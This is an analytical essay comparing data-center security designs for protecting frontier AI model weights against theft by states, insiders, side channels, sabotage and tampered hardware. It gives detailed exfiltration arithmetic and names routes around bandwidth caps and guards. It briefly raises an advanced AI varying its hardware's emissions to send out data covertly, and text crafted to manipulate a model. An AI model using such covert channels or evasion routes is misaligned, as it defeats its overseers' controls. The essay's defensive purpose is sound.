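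In practice, companies have reasons to spread the weights across sites. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) mentions running models in other companies' clouds, on customers' premises, and closer to users to reduce delays. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and used chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when the article appeared. elsiejang1 points out that the weakest of these chips and sites determines how safe the weights are.

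Suppose a state has a 2 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from any one site, and each attempt is independent. With 20 sites, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 percent

The 2 percent figure is illustrative. Sites that share the same chips and software would share weaknesses, so the discovery of one weakness could expose every site.

*CloakLM* (2026) argues that serving a model exposes it more than training does, because training usually runs on tightly controlled machines. In a shared cloud, the weights stay in accelerator memory for long periods, in large continuous blocks that the software reads in a predictable order. An attacker might reach them through another customer's virtual machine or by tapping a connection. CloakLM's defence breaks up and rearranges the blocks, which makes it harder to rebuild the model from a raw copy of the memory. This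 could slow a thief, but someone who also learned the arrangement could undo it.

### Protecting weights in buildings the company can't guard

The design by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic is meant for these situations. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host computer, the network and the storage. Irregular says the paper goes beyond the brief directions on confidential computing in RAND's 2024 study, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote.

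The model's owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the site, where they can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. The host starts a small loader program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The loader contains no secrets and can communicate only through one fixed channel to the host. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key through attestation and runs the model. In the most private version, users encrypt their questions so that only the TEE can read them.

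Because the loader can read everything, both the model's owner and the cloud provider need to know that it won't leak anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties inspect its source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program from the source code and checks that the results are identical. This would expose a compromised build computer that had inserted malicious code.

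The company also has to decide where to keep the key. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account could change the access policy and decrypt the weights. A key service on the company's own machine avoids that risk but needs a secure outside connection and careful engineering. The third option is to put the key service inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this.

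For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. This would work well for the analysts' single rack. At the public service, the failure rate in the table implies a restart about every half hour, so the key service would seldom stay offline for long.

Old versions of the loader are another danger. If the company finds a flaw in one but forgets to revoke its access to keys, an attacker can run that version and exploit the flaw. Thieves can also copy the encrypted weights now and decrypt them later if they steal the key or break the encryption.

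With this design, a company has to trust far fewer people, because under normal conditions neither the cloud's administrators nor the customer can read the weights. It is also practical for large products. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Meta and Google already offer TEE-based services to hide users' data from the company running the servers. NVIDIA's reference design for customers' sites also hides the questions and answers from the model's provider.

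But trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't turn an ordinary building into an SL5 site. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper lists physical attacks and forged attestation among the remaining risks, and researchers have since demonstrated both against server TEEs. A large model also needs links between accelerators, and the paper doesn't cover their security.

Confidential inference is therefore suitable for serving the public if the company can tolerate some risk that a state will steal the model. If theft of the model would be a disaster, the company could serve the public from hardened halls or offer a weaker model instead. For data centers abroad, Brookings similarly recommends asking which assets and workloads can go in which countries and under what conditions.

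### Why internal agents need more than a sealed inference site

A company's own agents may be the most important users to protect. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, more than from serving customers. The 100,000 agents in the table need only 50 racks, less than a third of one Abilene hall, but the kind of work they do poses a difficulty.

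An analyst's request ends with an answer, whereas an agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Letting agents run code beside the weights would defeat the purpose of fixed software, because nobody would have reviewed their new programs before the site opened. An attack in one of these programs would start on the same side of the diodes as the model.

If the programs ran outside the secure site and the site exchanged data with the outside once an hour, an agent that needed to run 200 commands one after another would take more than eight days. Continuous connections would remove the delay, but the agents would produce about 630 TB of text a year, more than 300 times the size of the weights. Most of that text could be reasoning that stays inside, but if even 1 percent left, it would be 63 times the 100 GB a year in RAND's example cap.

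Agents also need outside material, such as software libraries and new research papers, but under the SL5 draft they could not simply go online for it. External data has to wait in an isolated area for automated checks and human review, because it might contain text designed to manipulate a model.

Thiergart and colleagues propose two areas that would separate the model from the programs it writes. The model would stay in the Weight Enclave, and its experiments would run in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network, so even a malicious program would have no direct access to the weights. The company would still have to harden both areas.

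Agents that do AI research produce ideas and code that also need protection. RAND has a separate framework for protecting the ideas, with five security levels and 44 routes of attack. Guarding only the racks that run the model would leave those ideas exposed wherever else the experiments run.

Internal agents therefore fit best in a hardened block like the one for training, with one area for the model and another for running code. The company could put the block next to the training halls, so new versions of the model would not have to leave the hardened area to reach the agents. A small sealed site could still handle simpler internal work, such as reviewing documents or answering questions about a fixed set of files.

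## Which attacks does each design leave open?

A vault beside ordinary halls leaves the live weights open to anyone who gets into the halls or their network. A hardened training block closes most of those routes. Hardening the whole campus adds little protection against theft and brings more people inside the guarded area. None of the three designs protects much against attacks on power and cooling, the loss of research methods, or hardware tampered with before delivery.

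The comparison assumes a one-trillion-parameter model, with 2 TB of weights, on an eight-building campus like Abilene. In the vault design, all eight buildings have ordinary commercial security. The hardened-block design hardens one building, and the hardened-campus design hardens all eight.

### Theft over the network

A thief who breaks into the company's network from another country never has to pass a guard. If the thief takes over the machines that hold the weights, the last defence is the cap on outbound data. The company enforces the cap in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry data faster than the cap allows, so an attacker who controls the software can't raise it. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt.

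The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the cap. At 1 Mb/s, that is

2 TB × 8 bits per byte / 1,000,000 bits per second = 16 million seconds, or 185 days

| Outbound cap | All 2 TB | Copy at 4 bits per weight | A quarter of the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 25 kb/s | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

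The bottom row roughly matches RAND's example of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. The last column matters because RAND warns that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

A cap also has to apply to all traffic combined. One of RAND's options for SL3 gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the 4-bit copy in ten months.

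Anthropic already had such limits on outbound bandwidth when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among the measures that protect its weights, along with systems that require two people to authorise an action. According to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), the limits are meant to prevent theft of the complete weights. Anthropic aimed these measures at non-state attackers. It said at the time that it expected to lower the limits further, until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

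RAND's experts disagreed about whether caps on outgoing data are effective and how much they disrupt legitimate work. Both sides can be right, because systems differ in how much data they have to send out.

A public product that generates 116 million tokens a second sends out about 3.7 Gb/s of text. A cap that allowed this would also let the weights out in 72 minutes. To avoid being noticed by customers, a thief could use only 1 percent of the traffic and still finish in five days. A training block might send out only 1 GB of charts and test results a day, and at that rate the full weights would take five and a half years to leave. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the model must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave, or the company needs other controls.

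The bandwidth cap must cover every system that holds the weights, even if the guarded room is small. If a company caps its vault at 25 kb/s but leaves the training halls on an ordinary 100 Gb/s connection, a thief with access to the halls' network could take the weights in under three minutes without entering the vault.

A company that builds a vault could also cap how much data leaves its ordinary halls, without rebuilding them. This would stop much remote theft at little cost, and any company training a frontier model should do it. But someone inside a hall could bypass the cap by carrying out a drive or connecting a hidden cable or radio, so the cap depends on guards and searches.

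If some halls on a hardened campus serve the public, a single bandwidth cap for the whole campus would have to allow several gigabits a second. The company would need separate zones inside the campus, with a tight cap on training and a looser one on the public product. A training block has this separation from the start.

### Insiders

A state that recruits an employee may not need to break in. The designs differ in how many people can physically reach machines with readable weights. A vault might have 20 staff, compared with about 125 in one Abilene building and 1,000 on the whole campus.

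As an illustration, suppose a state has a 0.1 percent chance of recruiting any given person, and each attempt is independent. With n people, its chance of recruiting at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Area | People | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 20 | 2 percent | 0.02 percent |
| One building | 125 | 12 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Whole campus | 1,000 | 63 percent | 26 percent |

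A state would choose its targets carefully, so the real chances could be much higher. But the table shows why the number of people matters, and why a two-person rule helps a small group most. If nobody can work alone, the attacker needs two recruits, which cuts the risk by a factor of about 16 in one building but only by a little more than half across the campus.

The two recruits would also have to work the same shift. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

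Few people can enter the vault, but it protects only the keys and stored copies of the weights. During training, the live weights are in the data halls, and ordinary security may let many of the 1,000 workers in. Supporters of the vault can argue that few of these workers have passwords to the training system. Restricting passwords helps stop someone from logging in and copying files, but it does much less to stop a technician from attaching a device to a server.

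The SL5 draft requires a company to escort visitors and log everything they do. This lets the company use outside specialists without vetting them all, which is the best answer to the objection that nobody could vet a whole campus. But the escort has to understand the work well enough to tell a normal repair from an attack, and to do so quickly, because the known attacks on server TEEs take only minutes.

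Private vetting is also limited because the company could use only records that private employers can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff complete a form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. For the two highest levels, the company would also interview applicants and their references, and it would screen people at the top level again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting is enough without government help.

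In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearance processes are too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She wants new forms of vetting that could admit non-citizens. A smaller hardened area would make vetting easier because fewer people would need the most thorough checks.

Coworkers can provide some warning. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. A good reporting system is useful, but a company can't rely on it.

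A guard at the door cannot stop an insider who logs in from elsewhere, so a company needs the same limits on access to the weights under all three designs. At SL3, RAND would let up to 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them under an output limit.

### Radio, sound and power signals

Even with no cable connected, a hall can leak information through its computers' radio emissions and power fluctuations. A hidden transmitter could also send data out as sound or vibration, or through power lines, cooling pipes or a concealed optical fibre.

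MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from a nonprofit research institute, examines whether a data center could block these channels without new chips or a new building. It starts from a basic limit in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the greatest number of bits a channel can carry per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A defender can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1 kb/s, the signal power must be less than a millionth of the noise power.

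MIRI proposes four layers of defence:

1. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters and cables.
2. Metal enclosures and electrical filters weaken any signal that tries to leave.
3. Jammers add noise that an attacker can't predict.
4. Sensors listen for signals that should not be there. They can subtract the jammer's known noise or listen while it briefly switches off.

The example design puts these defences around groups of eight racks. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers they protect. Nobody has built the system, and the estimate comes from three weeks of research. It also assumes that guards, cameras and fences already protect the site.

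MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, an attacker would need about 25 years to steal a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, but only about a twentieth of a second to steal a 256-bit decryption key. A company that followed this design would therefore need much stronger protection for its keys, and a small vault would be a good way to provide it.

The attacker in MIRI's study is also different. It is a country that has agreed to limits on AI and lets inspectors monitor its data center. The country loses if the inspectors catch it cheating even once, so several imperfect defences can add up to a strong deterrent. A thief stealing a company's secrets may need to succeed only once and might accept being caught afterwards, so much of that deterrence is lost, although the physical limits on each channel still apply.

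The SL5 draft has stricter shielding rules. It calls for rack enclosures that reduce radio signals by a factor of 10 billion over a wide range of frequencies, partly out of concern that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a computer's emissions to send messages. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some existing enclosures already achieve this reduction over much of the range.

In the workshop and follow-up discussions behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' RAND report on research secrets, some participants with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that such measures were necessary or cost-effective. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Published evidence doesn't settle the disagreement because agencies rarely reveal how often they use these methods.

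Enclosures like MIRI's could be a cheap improvement for a vault with ordinary halls. They would make remote eavesdropping harder without requiring the floor to be rebuilt, but would offer less protection against an insider who can open them. A hardened campus needs shielding for eight buildings, compared with one for a hardened block.

### Sabotage

A vault keeps a clean copy of the model but does not prevent sabotage. An attacker could destroy the power or cooling equipment, or quietly alter the training data, code or weights so that the model turns out worse.

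After an open attack, the company could resume from the last checkpoint in the vault if it had another place to train. Without one, the stoppage would cost far more than the lost training. Epoch AI's $31.2 billion cost estimate for Abilene comes to about $17 million a day when spread over five years. At that rate, the six-month outage that Harris and Harris describe would waste about $3 billion.

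Covert tampering is harder to recover from because the company has to know which copy is clean. Suppose someone starts altering a six-week run and the company discovers it 20 days later. If the vault keeps only the last seven daily checkpoints, all of them are bad. Keeping 60 would take about 840 TB, which is affordable, but the company would still lose 20 days of work. It would also have to find out how the attacker got in, or it could happen again.

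Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more important as rivals draw level. Stealing the leader's model helps a country that is far behind a great deal, but a country with an equally good model gains less from theft and could still pull ahead by slowing its rival. She expects this incentive to be strongest when AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because each improvement would then speed up the next. A delay of weeks or months at that point might put the victim permanently behind.

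Thiergart's argument depends on research speeding up sharply, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how long a delay would have to last to be decisive. Someone who considers theft the main danger could also reply that there will always be other capable states further behind, and Thiergart agrees that such states would still have reasons to attack. Her argument therefore supports defending against sabotage as well as theft, but it doesn't justify weaker protection for the weights.

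Hardened halls make covert tampering harder, because fewer people can reach the machines and all code needs approval. They protect power and cooling much less, because most of that equipment is outside the computing buildings. Whichever design it chooses, a company worried about physical attack should guard the power and cooling equipment separately and keep spare parts.

If a site has only one hardened block, disabling that building could stop all protected training. On a hardened campus, the run could move to another hardened building, as long as the two don't share the power or cooling equipment that failed. A second site would be a safer backup, but it would give thieves another place to attack.

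Measures against theft can help a saboteur. At SL5, RAND puts weight security well above keeping the system running. If every alarm shuts down a rack, an attacker might stop a training run by setting off alarms. The company would need spare capacity and a quick way to inspect hardware and return it to service.

### Research methods

The methods used to build models are worth stealing as well as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learned these methods could build better models with the same chips.

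A guarded room protects methods poorly, because researchers need them every day and share them in code, documents and meetings. An outbound cap is almost useless for protecting them, since some of the most valuable ideas take only a few sentences to explain, and a 10-kilobyte description would pass through a 25 kb/s cap in about three seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, who ranked human intelligence as the greatest concern. This includes bribing or extorting staff, placing a spy as a job candidate, and drawing information out of employees in conversation. The experts also thought some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for an amateur.

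The main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At the second of the report's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, and the fourth separates their data with encryption. At the top level, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and staff may face travel bans and live on site.

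These rules could damage the research they protect, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult if each person may know only one. Thiergart expects that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the burden is heavy and leave each company to decide which methods justify it. A company could reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its methods.

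One objection to both kinds of hardening is that they protect the weights but not the ideas behind them, such as training methods. Supporters can reply that a thief can use stolen weights almost at once, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. A method may also lose its value when others discover it. But a good one can improve many future models, so for a well-equipped state it may be worth more than any single set of weights.

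The SL5 draft covers more of this problem than a vault does because it brings researchers' offices and other development work into the protected network, but researchers still take what they know home with them.

### Hardware that arrives already tampered with

Every design has to let in new equipment, and the guards may bring in an accelerator, network card or power supply that a state altered at the factory or during shipping. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism.

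They want companies to vet suppliers and subcontractors, use several suppliers where possible, and check critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. RAND would go further at SL5 and allow only hardware developed by the company itself or recommended by highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies. Few companies could follow that rule for accelerators, because few suppliers make the best ones. A US government program certifies trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when they are working on a government contract.

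Inspecting everything may not be practical either. At one hour each, checking the 50,000 accelerators in one building would take about 25 person-years, and checking the whole campus would take 200. A company could inspect a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the machines are tampered with and the company checks n of them, MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a campus has 50,000 servers and the company inspects 500. If an attacker altered 1 percent of the servers, the company would almost certainly find at least one. The chance would fall to 27 percent if the attacker altered 32 servers, and to 1 percent if the attacker altered only one. These figures assume that inspecting an altered server always reveals the tampering.

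The risk of weight theft also depends on how the training run distributes the model across servers. In a fully sharded run, one compromised server could be enough to steal the weights. A layout like the one used to pre-train Kimi K2 would require compromising 32 servers that hold the right parts of the model, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the attack.

A hardened block still helps when a spy's device is already inside, because the device has to get the data out. The cap on outbound data, the shielding and the searches at the door all restrict this, whereas in an ordinary hall with a fast connection the device could send the weights straight to the thief. None of these measures would stop a device built to damage the hardware or corrupt a training run.

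### The three designs compared

The table assumes that each hardened design has a tight outbound cap around training and that the vault design has one only around the vault.

| Attack | Vault with ordinary halls | One hardened building | Hardened campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network theft of live weights | Open until the company caps the halls too | Very slow | Very slow, if public services have a separate zone |
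| Theft of stored copies and keys | Well protected in the vault | Well protected if all copies stay inside | Well protected, but in more places |
| Insider at a machine | Up to 1,000 people, often alone | About 125, in pairs or with escorts | About 1,000, in pairs or with escorts |
| Radio, sound and power signals | Halls exposed | One building to shield | Eight buildings to shield |
| Covert tampering with a run | Old clean copies help recovery | Harder to carry out; old copies still needed | Harder to carry out; old copies still needed |
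| Attack on power or cooling | Model survives, but training stops | All protected training may stop | Another building may take over if its utilities still work |
| Theft of research methods | Open | Partly protected if offices are included | Partly protected if offices are included |
| Hardware tampered with before delivery | Can send data out through the halls | Data theft restricted; 50,000 accelerators to check | Data theft restricted; 400,000 accelerators to check |
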